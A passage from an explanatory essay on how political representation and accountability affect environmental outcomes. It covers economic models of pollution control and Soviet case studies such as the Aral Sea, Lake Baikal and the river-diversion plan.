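# Political representation and environmental outcomes in democracies and autocracies

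## Why political voice might protect the environment

Scholars have argued since the 1970s over whether democracies or autocracies take better care of air, water, forests and the climate. The case for democracy rests on political voice. People who breathe bad air can write to newspapers, vote, form associations, sue or protest, and officials who expect this have a reason to prevent the harm. Critics reply that voters often put jobs and cheap energy first, and that a government that doesn't need to please them can act faster. In *Democracy and the Environment*, Baragwanath and Gulzar (2026) surveyed the research and found at best a weak positive correlation between democracy and environmental results. They think "democracy" is too broad a category to explain much, and that results depend on decision-makers' incentives, what citizens can find out, and how far ahead both groups look. These factors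 also matter in other institutions, including firms and agencies that AI systems may one day largely run.

### Commons, externalities and the people who bear the harm

A commons is a resource that many people depend on and that is hard to keep anyone from using, such as air, a river, a forest or the climate. Anyone who takes more from it keeps the whole gain but bears only part of the loss. Sekeris (2015), in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*, gives the example of the Atlantic bluefin tuna. All fishermen want the species to survive, but a fish that escapes one net will probably end up in another, so each fisherman has little reason to hold back. Countries face the same temptation when they set fishing quotas.

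An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produces it. In *Environmental Politics and Economic Development*, the economist Roger Congleton (2002) gives the textbook example of a factory that releases waste into the air or a river, harming the health or fields of people downwind or downstream. He points out that neither the factory nor its customers have a reason to count that harm, so the factory makes too much of its product and dumps too much waste. Laws addressed such problems as early as about 1700 BCE, when the Code of Hammurabi allowed a man to be sold to pay for ruined corn if his neglected dam burst and flooded the fields.

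Affected people are those harmed by a decision, whether or not they have a say in it. The economist Ronald Coase observed that they could in principle solve the problem without government. For example, the neighbours of a polluting factory could band together and pay it to handle its waste differently. Congleton answers that somebody would first have to organise them, get them to agree on how to make decisions, and collect the money, and few people have a reason to do that. Lobbying the government for a rule or a tax costs them less, partly because they no longer have to compensate the factory and its customers in full. Congleton concludes that once a government knows that pollution is harming others, the pollution that remains is a result of policy. If that is right, how much pollution remains depends greatly on whom the government listens to.

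Przeworski (2024), in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, calls a regime democratic if and only if its people are free to choose governments and to remove them. Besides elections, this requires rights to speak and organise, neutral election officials and predictable law. An autocracy is a regime whose people cannot remove the government in this way. Most countries fall between full democracy and full autocracy, so researchers often measure democracy on a scale. Przeworski's definition deliberately leaves out good outcomes such as justice or equality. This lets researchers test whether democracies have cleaner air, which they could not do if clean air were part of the definition.

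A democracy may or may not give people representation and accountability. People affected by a decision have representation when someone with a share in making it answers to them or is charged with acting for them. They have accountability when they can find out what was done and penalize the decision-maker. A fishing village with a seat on the river board has representation, but even without a seat it has some accountability if it can find out who licensed a discharge and take that person to court. People seek both through channels of influence, such as the press, elections, associations, courts, protest and formal complaints. A country can hold free elections and still leave a particular village with hardly any of these channels.

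### The chain from harm to remedy

Suppose a smelter upstream of a town releases lead. Political voice can stop the pollution only if several conditions are met. Someone has to notice the harm, which is easy when fish die but hard when lead builds up in children's blood. Someone has to trace the lead to the smelter rather than to old pipes or petrol fumes, and the public has to learn of it. Enough people have to care more about the harm than about the smelter's wages, and they need a way to punish whoever licensed the smelter. Once that person orders a filter, someone has to check that the operator installs it and keeps it running.

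Most arguments for democracy concern one or two of these steps. In *Does Democracy Guarantee (De)forestation?*, Gaarder and Vadlamannati (2017) summarise five that the political scientist Rodger Payne put forward in 1995. He argued that information flows freely in democracies; that governments answer to public opinion; that parties and voters learn from experience, including the failures of autocracies; that democracies join and honour more international agreements; and that their open markets give governments ways to steer firms through regulation. Only the first two work through the affected people. Open markets can also have the opposite effect, since firms in them can try to steer the government.

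Free information helps people notice, trace and publicise environmental damage, but it doesn't make them care about it. Povitkina (2015), in *Democracy, Bureaucratic Capacity and Environmental Performance*, notes that citizens with more pressing material needs often give the environment low priority. This also weakens electoral accountability, because each voter has one vote to cover taxes, schools, crime and everything else. A town that is angry about lead may still re-elect a mayor who repaired the roads. List and Sturm (2006) describe widespread scepticism that elections discipline politicians on such "secondary" issues, with environmental policy as a standard example.

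Autocrats may also be punished for pollution, even without elections. *Environmental Pollution and Authoritarian Politics*, a study of communist East Germany, treats pollution as a neglected threat to authoritarian rulers. They expand the economy to keep people content, but the resulting smoke can turn large parts of society against them. Revolutions, however, are rare and target the whole regime, so they are of little use against the manager of one smelter.

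The last step, carrying out a decision, has little to do with democracy as such. Povitkina distinguishes how a state makes decisions, which depends on how democratic it is, from whether it carries them out, which depends on its bureaucracy. Where corruption is common, an inspector and a firm can agree to underreport pollution, which makes a strict law ineffective. Using corruption as a stand-in for a weak bureaucracy, Povitkina compared carbon dioxide emissions per person across countries. Democracies emitted less than authoritarian regimes only where bureaucratic capacity was high. Because the study compares countries' averages, it cannot show what happens when a country changes. Carbon dioxide is also an odd test of this chain, because nobody in the town can smell it and most of its damage falls elsewhere. Still, a government can clearly give in to public pressure and then fail to do what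 it promised.

### Congleton's model: who decides, and what control costs them

The chain explains why officials might respond to affected people, and an older argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on protest or the press. Congleton (1992), in *Political Institutions and Pollution Control*, asked what standard of pollution control each kind of regime would choose if the person in charge did what suited them best. That person is the ruler in an autocracy and the median voter in a democracy, meaning the voter in the middle when all voters are ranked by how strict they want the rules to be.

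In the model, as *Can autocracies save climate?* (Comerford and Dzido, 2025) describes it, stricter standards lower the risk of environmental damage. At first they also raise national income, because healthier people produce more. Past some point they lower it, because firms have to use less productive technology and divert spending from output to clean-up. The ruler takes a larger share of national income than the median voter and so bears a larger share of that loss.

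Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Take a country of ten million people and a standard that would cost the economy $100 million a year. A ruler who takes a tenth of national income loses $10 million. The average citizen loses $10, and the median voter, who in nearly every country earns less than the average, loses a little less than that. Both breathe the same air. The voter will accept the standard if cleaner air is worth $10 a year, and the ruler only if it is worth $10 million. (On this argument alone even a selfish ruler would control some pollution, up to the point where control starts to shrink the economy.)

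Congleton's second assumption is that the autocrat plans less far ahead. Environmental measures tend to cost money now and bring benefits later. If a filter costs 10 this year and saves 3 in every later year, someone who plans for ten years saves 27 by spending 10. A ruler who expects to be gone after the third year would save only 6, and so refuses. Both assumptions lead the model to predict weaker environmental rules under autocracy. (Some later work cites Congleton for the opposite prediction, an error that Povitkina corrects.) In the data, Congleton found that political institutions explained environmental regulation better than a country's natural resources did. More democratic countries were more likely to sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, or to pass laws in support of it, but this doesn't show that their air was cleaner.

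The argument that a ruler's wealth leads to laxer environmental standards is weaker than it looks. Fredriksson, Neumayer and colleagues (2005), in *Environmentalism, democracy, and pollution control*, point out that richer people usually want more environmental quality, just as they want more of most goods, so a ruler's wealth could equally lead to stricter standards. An extra dollar matters less to the rich, so they will give up more dollars for clean air. If the value of an extra dollar halves every time income doubles, the two effects of wealth cancel exactly, and the ruler and the voter want the same standard. Whether the ruler wants a stricter or laxer standard than the voter therefore depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, which is not a feature of the political regime.

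The assumption that the ruler and the public breathe the same air may matter more. *Democracy, Inequality and the Environment when Citizens can Mitigate Privately* (Bernard, Hotte and Winer, 2010) models people who can buy protection from pollution, such as bottled water, air purifiers or a house in a cleaner district. If nobody can afford protection, an autocracy run by the rich and a full democracy choose the same policy, contrary to Congleton. If only the rich can afford it, they lose interest in clean air for everybody and the autocracy is dirtier. If protection is so cheap that nearly everyone buys it, the autocracy can be cleaner, because the poor, once they have some protection, will no longer pay much for cleaner air while the rich still will. The middle case seems closest to most real cities. There the autocracy is dirtier, as Congleton concluded, but the reason is that the rulers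 can protect themselves from pollution that other people have to breathe.

The assumption about time horizons is also open to dispute. In a well-known model by the economists Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson, an autocrat plans far ahead and so avoids plundering the economy that provides tax revenue. Comerford and Dzido added climate change to that model. Their autocracy had lower total emissions than their democracy, but only because it grew more slowly and kept consumption down. The democracy emitted less per unit of output and invested more in renewable energy. Even in theory, then, which system does better depends on whether one measures total emissions or emissions per unit of output.

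### A rule for a single project

These strands fit into one inequality. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the works named here. A decision-maker approves a project if

bB > (e + ps + c)D

where

- B is the project's total benefit and D the total damage it does, in the same units;
- b is the share of the benefit that reaches the decision-maker, as profit, tax revenue, bribes or credit for growth;
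- e is the decision-maker's own exposure, the share of the damage that he or she suffers directly;
- p is the chance that affected people learn of the harm;
- s is the penalty they can impose per unit of known damage;
- c is the penalty that a superior sets per unit of damage, whatever the public knows.

A project with a benefit of 100 and damage of 300 would leave society 200 worse off, so it should not go ahead. The decision-maker gets a twentieth of the benefit (b = 0.05), suffers a thousandth of the damage (e = 0.001) and has no superior who cares (c = 0). Affected people can impose a penalty of 0.05 per unit of damage they know about.

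If they learn of the harm six times in ten (p = 0.6), the left side is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the right side is (0.001 + 0.6 × 0.05) × 300 = 9.3, so the decision-maker refuses the project. If p falls to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the left side is still 5, but the right side drops to (0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05) × 300 = 1.05, so the decision-maker approves it. The decision changes at a p of about 0.31.

One failed step is enough to turn the first case into the second. Suppose that noticing the harm, tracing it and making it public each succeed 85 times in 100. The chance that all three succeed, p, is then about 0.6. If censors let through only 7 findings in 100, while scientists notice and trace harm as well as before, p falls to about 0.05.

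The decision-maker's own exposure to the damage has little effect in this example, adding only 0.3 to the right side against a private gain of 5. Exposure alone would stop the project only if the decision-maker personally suffered a sixtieth of all the damage, and people who can choose where they live rarely suffer that much.

Even when voice works, it works imperfectly. With p at 0.6, the decision-maker feels about 3 percent of the damage but 5 percent of the benefit, and would still approve a project with a benefit of 100 and damage of 150. Too large a penalty would have the opposite effect, blocking projects whose benefits exceed their damage. The rule also describes only the decision and leaves out enforcement, without which refusing a project protects no one. The argument that autocracies can protect the environment better would have to enter through the term c, since a determined central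 government can set a high penalty for its own officials without consulting voters.

### Where the chain can break in a democracy

Sometimes the voters themselves gain from the damage. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between*, von Stein (2020) argues that the link between elections and environmental policy depends on what citizens want, and finds strong support for this in cross-country data. Voters in the US state of Washington rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and again in 2018. Jobs matter more to voters in poor countries, and Gaarder and Vadlamannati find that democracy is associated with less forest below an income of roughly $8,200 per person, one sign that elections can speed up forest loss. In the rule, jobs that win votes raise b. Doubling b to 0.1 in the example raises the left side to 10, so the project goes ahead even though people know about the harm. Accountability works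 in that case, but not for the people who bear the damage. Some of those people may have no vote. In *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies*, Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger examine how democracies improve their record at home by moving pollution to other countries.

Organised industry can also defeat a majority that wants cleaner air. A few firms each have a lot to lose from a pollution tax and can easily agree to fight it. Many people breathe the smoke, but each loses only a little and would rather someone else paid for the campaign for a tax. Fredriksson and colleagues modelled a government that weighs campaign contributions against the general welfare, and that considers welfare only to the extent that people are likely to vote and the next election is competitive. They then compared how much lead 104 countries allowed in petrol. Countries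 with more environmental lobby groups tended to allow less. Turnout made no difference by itself, but close competition between parties was associated with less lead, especially where many people voted. In the developing countries taken alone, turnout never made a difference.

This comparison cannot rule out that a third factor, such as education, explains both the lobby groups and the cleaner petrol. But the pattern fits the idea that voting has little effect unless politicians could lose office. For the same reason, the freedom to organise can help or harm the environment. Von Stein finds that the effect of civil liberties on the environment depends on which groups hold power, and an oil company can use a free press and open access to legislators at least as well as a village can.

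International IDEA's *Climate Change and Democracy* reports the argument that short terms of office lead parties to concentrate on immediate gains and the interests of today's voters. Politicians can also announce a bold climate policy but time it so that the costs fall on their successors. This complicates Congleton's model, which contrasts a far-sighted voter with a short-sighted autocrat, because politicians write the regulations, and a minister with three years left may look no further ahead than an insecure dictator. If the damage will surface only after the minister has gone, s is close to zero however well informed the public is. Povitkina suggests that a capable civil service also helps here, because it keeps policies going when governments change. Autocracies do not reliably avoid the problem, and they too reverse policies without warning.

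### Measuring the effect of voice

Rich countries tend to be both democratic and relatively clean, so a simple comparison between countries can mistake the effect of wealth for the effect of political voice. Difference-in-differences instead compares the change in places where a rule changed with the change over the same period in places where it did not. Suppose one province opens its factories' pollution records to the public and its neighbour keeps them closed. Over five years, soot falls from 80 to 60 units in the first province and from 70 to 62 in the second. The neighbour's fall of 8 units is an estimate of how much soot would have fallen in the first province anyway, for reasons such as better engines or a recession. The remaining 12 units of the first province's fall are the estimated effect of opening the records. This estimate is right only if soot in the first province would otherwise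 have fallen by 8 units too. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether pollution followed similar trends in the two places in the years before the change.

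## The Soviet Union before 1985: pollution without a free press or elections

The Soviet state owned nearly every factory, mine and farm in the country, so an order from Moscow could in principle have cleaned up any of them. Hill (1992), in *Environmental Problems under Socialism*, recalls that the economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a socialist state would account for the costs of pollution better than capitalists do. Soviet doctrine held much the same. A minister had little to fear from people living downwind of a smelter. The leadership could set the penalty from above (the term c in the rule for a single project) as high as it liked, but it barely tried to do so until the 1970s.

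### How a plant came to pollute

Planners in Moscow gave each ministry an output target, counted mostly in physical units such as tonnes of steel, and the ministry divided it among its plants. A director who met the target earned a bonus, often a third or even half of his salary. Ziegler (1981) notes in *Policy Alternatives in Soviet Environmental Protection* that nobody earned a bonus for clean water. Treating waste properly could take 20 to 30 percent of a plant's basic investment fund and did nothing to help meet the target. One manager told the party newspaper *Pravda* that he had no time for the environment while he was trying to rescue that day's plan, according to the CIA's *Environmental Protection in the Soviet Union* (1985).

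From 1975 the national plan set money aside for pollution control, but much of it stayed unspent. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced 11 billion roubles for 1976–80, of which Ziegler estimated nearly 2 billion would be left over. Coal enterprises spent only 48 percent of their allocation for cleaner air. Directors who wanted a filter had trouble getting one because the construction organisations put production projects first. Once installed, the equipment often did little. In 1982, 40 percent of the gas-cleaning and dust-collecting units at the power ministry's plants were faulty or worked badly. A cement plant in Semipalatinsk polluted more for three years after it installed its equipment, because it raised output beyond what the equipment could handle.

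Most of the officials responsible for preventing pollution worked for the ministries that caused it. Tolmazin (1988) explains in *Trends in Soviet Policies for Developing Water Resources* that Soviet doctrine assigned each natural resource to a "leading sector" of the economy, which would both use and protect it. The Ministry of Agriculture looked after farmland, the Ministry of Fisheries looked after fish, and the ministry responsible for irrigation looked after the rivers. Each production ministry had an environmental department, whose staff answered to the people they were supposed to check. In 1978 the government created a state committee outside the ministries to monitor pollution, but gave it few enforcement powers.

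The fines were tiny. A plant that ruined a hectare of farmland with an illegal dump risked a fine of 100 roubles, about a seventieth of the 6,940 roubles it had to pay to build on the same hectare legally. Some plants reportedly paid their fines out of profits they would otherwise have handed to the state. Hill adds that some managers could include fines in the budget they got from their ministry.

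Soviet environmental rules looked strict on paper. Between 1968 and 1980 the country adopted major laws on land, water, minerals, forests, air and wildlife, and the 1977 constitution committed the state to keeping air and water pure. The draft water law would have made polluters pay for the losses they caused and held officials personally liable, but the final text omitted both provisions. A 1979 resolution did penalize managers who failed to carry out environmental plans, by taking away at least a quarter of any bonus. Ziegler thought this could matter if ministries applied it consistently.

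Government inspectors twice ordered the managers of a fertiliser plant on the Dnestr river to strengthen a dam that held back chemical waste, but the managers ignored them. When the dam burst in September 1983, the spill killed more than 2,200 tonnes of fish and left large cities in Ukraine and Moldavia without drinking water for several weeks. Yuri Andropov, then the country's leader, attacked past environmental policy in a speech to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The next month the Politburo, the party's highest body, publicly reprimanded five industrial ministers for neglecting pollution in a Siberian coal region. During 1983 the state committee also shut 71 production lines, for an average of one week each.

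The leadership could therefore raise the penalty when it wanted to, and some of this pressure seems to have worked. The CIA reported that air emissions from fixed sources fell by 12 percent between 1975 and 1982, and monitored discharges of polluted water by 28 percent. The CIA's *Industrial Pollution in the USSR* (1989) notes that plants sometimes supplied false data, so these figures need some caution. Some of the obstruction also came from the leaders, who wanted output too and let environmental protection's share of total investment fall from 1.8 percent in 1975 to about 1.3 percent.

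### What people could find out

State censors controlled what appeared in print, and from 1967 the weather service wrote confidential reports on pollution, according to Forestier-Peyrat (2015), in *An Environmental History of Russia*. Senior officials could read more than the public could. A Soviet lecturer writing as Boris Komarov described a special journal for high-level bureaucrats and specialists, which had published an estimate that noxious gases had reached hazardous levels in more than 1,000 Soviet cities. Komarov's book circulated underground and was published in the West.

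Local people sometimes identified the harm and its source but could not end it. In Iskitim, a Siberian town full of cement and chemical works, a doctor who screened residents for lung disease found that 40 percent had some degree of silicosis, which comes from breathing mineral dust. He told the city's party committee. When he kept asking for controls on the factories, the authorities moved him to another job. In Kirishi, near Leningrad, the asthma rate rose twentyfold within months of the opening of a synthetic protein plant in the mid-1970s. The health rules classed the plant's dust as practically harmless, and scientists declared it hazardous only ten years later. Local health officials halted production at least 12 times, but each time the ministry in charge pressed successfully for the plant to restart.

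Soviet newspapers printed a good deal about pollution. The CIA's analysts took much of their 1985 evidence from the Soviet press, including its complaints about idle filters and lazy managers. Economists argued in academic journals that polluters should pay. One of them, V. Shkatov, suggested in 1968 that a plant pay three kopeks for every cubic metre of heavily polluted water it released and receive two for every cubic metre it cleaned fully. The leadership could tolerate such criticism because it wanted better-run plants. But Tolmazin writes that nobody could question the big construction projects. Ziegler concluded that reformers had access to the press and even to the top leaders, but no organisation strong enough to compete with the ministries.

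Enthusiasts founded a Soviet conservation society in 1924, and it eventually had some 25 million members, more than the population of most countries. Schools and workplaces signed many of them up, and officials acceptable to the party ran the society. It planted trees and gave lectures, but had no noticeable effect on what the ministries did. A society a tenth of its size would probably have put more pressure on ministers if its members had been free to choose their own leaders and sue factories.

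Secrecy also harmed the government. Leaders often received distorted reports on environmental performance because the reports reached them through the ministries responsible for it. A free press helps people affected by pollution, and it also informs leaders of problems their subordinates are hiding. Without that information, an autocrat who sincerely wants to clean up rivers may fail.

### The Aral Sea

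The Aral Sea, a salt lake between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was once larger than any of North America's Great Lakes except Superior. It depended on the Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers. Bruno notes in *A New Environmental History of Socialist States* that irrigation in the region began long before the revolution, and that Soviet engineers built on what the tsars had left. The communist government decided early on that the country should grow all its own cotton. From the 1950s it expanded the canals until, in most years, very little river water reached the sea.

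Planners knew roughly what irrigation would do to the Aral Sea. In 1964 Aleksandr Asarin, an engineer at the state's Hydroproject Institute, pointed out that the lake was doomed. He later explained that the irrigation was part of five-year plans approved by the Politburo, and that nobody lower down would have dared to contradict them. Many planners also thought losing the lake was worthwhile, since a cubic metre of water brought in more money when used for cotton than for fishing. They gave much less thought to dust, disease and what would become of the fishing towns.

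The Aral Sea's level began to fall in the early 1960s. It was about 8 metres below its 1960 level by 1980 and about 11 metres below it by 1985, although the CIA's report of that year still put the fall at 7 metres. By 1985 the shoreline had retreated by up to 40 kilometres. Hill, drawing on 1988 work by the geographer Philip Micklin, puts the total loss since 1960 at 40 percent of the area and 66 percent of the volume. Twenty of the 24 native fish species disappeared, as did the fishery, which had employed 60,000 people in the 1950s. The port of Muynak ended up more than 40 miles from the water, and the government shipped in frozen fish from 1,750 miles away to keep a processing plant open.

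Wind blew salt from the dry bed of the Aral Sea over farms and towns, along with traces of pesticides that had washed down from the cotton fields. People near the mouths of the rivers drank water containing the same runoff. Karakalpakstan, the part of Uzbekistan south of the sea, had high rates of anaemia, hepatitis and infant death. It is hard to establish how much of this the shrinking sea caused, because the region was also poor and had bad sanitation and too few clinics.

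A fisherman in Muynak had nowhere to take a complaint. Tolmazin points out that Soviet environmental law covered small, visible offences such as a leaking pipe, but did not make it a crime to disrupt a whole river system. The ministry responsible for protecting the water was also taking it, and Uzbekistan's party leaders built their careers on cotton harvests. Von Geldern writes in *Cleaning up Lake Baikal* that the worst that Russian environmentalists could expect was for officials to ignore them, while the authorities treated environmentalists in the other republics as nationalists and brutally repressed them.

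Free elections might not have saved the Aral Sea, because far more voters would have lived off the irrigated land than off the fishery. Los Angeles, in a democracy, had drained Owens Lake by the 1920s to supply its growing population. Political voice would more plausibly have reduced the waste of water. According to a Soviet journal, half of the fresh water used for irrigation was wasted, and bad irrigation had severely damaged almost a fifth of Uzbekistan's arable land, which hurt the farmers themselves. They had little reason to save water, because it was free for agriculture even after the government began charging industry for it in 1979. With published figures on water use and a way to complain, both the fishing towns and the cotton farms might have pressed for lined canals, though nobody can know how much of the sea that would have saved.

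The Aral Sea kept shrinking after the Soviet Union broke up because the new Central Asian states also needed the income from cotton. In 2005 Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy, completed a dam that has since refilled part of the small northern basin.

### Lake Baikal

Lake Baikal in Siberia holds about a fifth of the world's fresh surface water, and most of its animals and plants live nowhere else. In the late 1950s planners chose its southern shore for a pulp mill because they wanted the nearby timber, and exceptionally pure water for making cellulose cord for aircraft tyres. Grigory Galazy, who ran a research institute on the lake, warned in the national press that the effluent would harm the tiny crustaceans that keep the water clear. Other scientists, journalists, fishermen and some of the country's best-known writers joined in. Mikhail Sholokhov, a Nobel laureate and a loyal communist,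 raised the matter at a party congress in 1966. *Literaturnaya gazeta*, the widely read weekly of the writers' union, took up the cause.

The authorities allowed the campaign against the mill for several reasons. Von Geldern explains that they did not regard the environment as a political issue, so people could oppose the mill without looking disloyal. The campaigners used the official press and asked the state to look after a national treasure. Russians had long thought of the lake as sacred, and Bruno credits much of its protection to nationalist feeling.

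The campaign did not stop the mill, which opened in 1966. By the early 1970s, islands of alkaline sewage were reportedly floating on the lake, and *Pravda* reported that the numbers of plants and animals near the outfall had dropped by a third to a half. The government then ordered more treatment units at the mill and had sunken logs cleared from the water, but it did not close the mill or make it change its product. The campaign may have had its largest effect on the Soviet press, since Ziegler thinks the dispute made environmental protection a legitimate subject for it to cover.

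The argument lasted two decades. In 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the government ordered the mill to stop making pulp by 1993 and switch to cleaner work. Time magazine reported that officials had referred about two dozen violations around the lake to prosecutors. The mill missed its deadline and closed for good only in 2013, long after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Hill lists Baikal among the great Soviet disasters, while Bruno calls its protection one of the most successful environmental efforts of the late Soviet period. Both may be right, because the damage was severe but local. One account describes a polluted zone 23 miles wide in a lake nearly 400 miles long. Because of the campaign, everybody knew about the mill, so p in the rule was close to 1. Nobody could vote against the minister or take the ministry to court, so s stayed low. Embarrassment was enough to get filters, which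 cost little compared with giving up the mill.

The press campaign may not be the only reason Baikal fared better than the Aral. A mill can add a filter and keep operating, whereas saving the Aral would have meant giving up a large part of the cotton crop. Baikal also had admirers in Moscow and Leningrad, while the Aral's fishermen had little support beyond their own communities.

### Was the Soviet record uniquely bad?

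After the Soviet Union collapsed, many Western writers judged its environmental damage to be severe. In *Ecocide in the USSR* (1992), Feshbach and the journalist Alfred Friendly described a country where 70 million people lived in 103 cities with air unfit to breathe, and where pollution had fouled three-quarters of the water. They suggested that Soviet communism might have died by ecocide, meaning the destruction of its own natural environment.

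On the eve of the Soviet collapse, the Soviet Union and the United States each released around 127 million tonnes of air pollutants a year, according to figures in American Experiment's *Capitalism is Saving the Planet Part 2*. Emissions from stationary sources, such as factories and power stations, were also about the same in both countries. The Soviet Union had more people, so it released somewhat less per person. The CIA, however, wrote that Soviet industry emitted nearly three times as much as American industry. The most likely explanation is that the CIA counted power stations in its Soviet figure but not in its American one.

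The Soviet Union compares much worse when pollution is measured per unit of output. The CIA put the Soviet economy at about half the size of the American one, which would mean twice as much pollution per unit and agrees with Komarov's estimate. Many economists now think the CIA overestimated the Soviet economy. If it was a third the size of the American one, the ratio would be three to one.

Popular accounts such as the blog post *socialism is bad for environment* (2019) cite a 1991 study by the economist Mikhail Bernstam for the best-known figure on waste, that market economies used about a third as much energy and steel per unit of GDP as socialist ones. The study, *The Wealth of Nations and the Environment* (Bernstam, 1990), first appeared in a supplement to the journal *Population and Development Review*, and the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, published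 it as a booklet in 1991. Other estimates are similar. The Polish economist Tomasz Żylicz found that the planned economies of Central and Eastern Europe needed two to three times as many inputs as Western Europe for the same output. Hill cites an estimate that Soviet manufacturing used four times as much energy per unit of GNP as manufacturing in the United States.

These ratios all depend on estimates of Soviet output, which were unreliable because planners set the prices, but a gap of two to four times is too large to be explained by errors in those estimates. Part of the gap reflects what the country produced rather than inefficiency. *The efficiency of energy use in the USSR* (Cooper and Schipper, 1992) found that the Soviet Union produced more steel and cement per person than most Western countries and shipped far more freight. Making a lot of steel takes a lot of energy even in efficient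 furnaces. Soviet furnaces were often inefficient, and wasting fuel did not reduce anyone's bonus.

Soviet citizens consumed little. Cooper and Schipper found that they had smaller homes, fewer appliances and far fewer cars than people in the West, and travelled only a third as much. This low standard of living offset much of the damage from wasteful production, so pollution per person could be fairly ordinary even though pollution per unit of output was among the highest in the world.

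National totals also don't show where the air pollution went. Soviet planners put heavy industry in and around cities, and no large industrial city met the World Health Organization's standards for clean air. Reported life expectancy in the steel city of Magnitogorsk was 52, against 69 in the country as a whole, although smoking, drinking and dangerous work probably explain part of the gap. The European part of the Soviet Union released nearly a third more sulphur dioxide than the European Community, though it had far fewer people.

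Bruno writes that most environmental historians of the Soviet Union have turned against the ecocide verdict over the past twenty years, concluding that the country resembled industrialised capitalist ones. They point to the *zapovedniki*, strict nature reserves that the state set aside for research, which numbered 61 and covered 3.9 million hectares by 1929. Stalin's government also had surprisingly strong rules to protect forests. Foster (2015), in *Late Soviet Ecology and the Planetary Crisis*, adds that Soviet scientists did pioneering work on the climate, though the regime had violently purged many leading ecologists in the 1930s and 1940s.

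The geographer Salvatore Engel-Di Mauro goes further in a 2021 book that Bruno reviews, arguing that socialist states did better than capitalist ones on most measures, with sulphur as the main exception. He says that between 1946 and 1991 their share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions was smaller than their share of its population. This is true only because he counts poor countries such as Mao's China along with the Soviet Union. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had about 5.5 percent of the world's people but, according to the CIA, produced about a fifth of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The United States emitted even more per person. Bruno, who is sympathetic to much of the book, objects that doing less damage is not the same as improving the environment.

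"Uniquely bad" is therefore too strong for the Soviet Union as a whole, but it is closer to the truth for people in the industrial cities and around the Aral Sea. They would also have been the most likely to benefit from a free press and elections.

### Silence, central planning and forced growth

Citizens' lack of political voice was only one of several problems with the Soviet system, and Hill barely mentions it. He blames the lack of private property. Bulgarian farmers, for instance, knew that heavy metals in their irrigation water were reducing their yields, and they could see which industrial plants the metals came from. But they did not own the land, so they had no legal claim to bring. A lawsuit would have pitted one part of the state against another, with the state also acting as judge. Hill also argues that without market prices, even a well-meaning planner could not have known what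 clean water was worth.

The argument about property is partly the argument about voice. A farmer who can sue a factory in an independent court has a channel of influence, and owning property is one way to gain the right to sue. The argument about prices is separate. A planned economy with a free press would still have lacked a market price for steel and might still have wasted it. But markets do not put a price on rivers by themselves, which is why capitalist countries also had filthy rivers until their governments acted.

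Bruno puts more weight on history. In 1929 Stalin forced the country into rapid industrialisation, and the state continued to put output first until the Soviet Union collapsed. Other communists had argued for a different path, and the secret police executed many of them in 1937 and 1938. The suppression of dissent therefore protected the plan itself as well as making its effects worse. Yet voters can also want rapid growth, and a freely elected Soviet government might have built many steelworks too.

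The two Germanies are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because they had the same history until 1945. In 1980 East Germany released a little over 4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and West Germany about 3 million, but West Germany had nearly four times as many people, so East Germany released about five times as much per person. Most of this difference came from the sulphurous brown coal that East Germany burned, so it is weak evidence about the effect of politics. The change over the next decade is better evidence. By 1989 West German emissions had dropped to about 1 million tonnes and East German emissions had risen to about 5 million, close to twenty times as much per person.

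Markets alone don't explain the West German drop, because West Germany had been a market economy all along. In 1983, after two years of newspaper alarm about dying forests and with the Greens newly in parliament, the government required large power stations to install equipment to remove sulphur. Forests were also dying along East Germany's southern border, but its government made environmental data secret in 1982. East Germany was also short of the Western currency it needed to buy scrubbers, so even a government that listened to the public might have acted slowly. The effects of secrecy and poverty are hard to separate there, and comparing only two countries can't settle what caused the difference.

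The Soviet Union itself came closer to doing so after 1985, when Gorbachev eased censorship while the ministries and their output plans stayed in place.

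## The Soviet Union after censorship eased

Glasnost ("openness") was Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of letting people publish and discuss much of what Soviet censors had suppressed. It began after he became leader in 1985 and expanded each year, alongside perestroika, his restructuring of the economy and the state. By 1988 people were also holding large demonstrations, though officials still disliked them. The same ministries continued to run the factories. In the rule for a single project, p (the chance that affected people learn of the harm) rose sharply and s (the penalty they can impose) rose somewhat, but most officials still gained as much from higher output.

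The years 1986 to 1991 therefore allow a useful before-and-after comparison, although censorship was not the only thing that changed. Gorbachev cared more about pollution than his predecessors had. Time reported that on early tours of the country he left the prepared routes to look at polluted rivers and ruined forests. The state was also running short of money, which made big projects easier to cancel regardless of public opinion. We also cannot observe what the Soviet Union would have done in those years if censorship had continued.

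### The plan to turn the rivers south

Soviet planners wanted to divert water to the dry south from rivers that flow into the Arctic. One part of the plan would have sent water from northern rivers into the Volga and on to the Caspian Sea. The other would have carried water from the Ob and the Irtysh, in Siberia, about 1,500 miles to the Aral Sea. The Los Angeles Times, in *Soviets Drop Plan to Divert Northern River Flow*, called the plan potentially the biggest public works project in history. Its sponsors promised plentiful cotton and grain, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved it in November 1984.

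Scientists had objected to the canals for a decade by then, mostly in private. *Building a Soviet Eco-Power while Looking at the Capitalist World* (Coumel, 2019) describes a 1974 meeting at the Academy of Sciences where a hydrologist attacked the enormous cost and a geographer doubted that thousands of kilometres of canals could hold their water. A physicist pointed out that the Soviet Union used four times as much water per unit of output as the United States. A 1978 decree nevertheless required the water ministry, which had an obvious interest in digging canals, to prepare the documents justifying them.

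The public heard little of this. In March 1982 the weekly *Literaturnaya gazeta*, which had earlier argued for protecting Lake Baikal, printed *The Idea Is Intriguing, But …* (1982) by the economist V. Perevedentsev. He argued that modernising Central Asia's irrigation, regulating its rivers and charging for water would achieve about as much at a fraction of the cost. Coumel calls the article the only public discussion of the project before Gorbachev.

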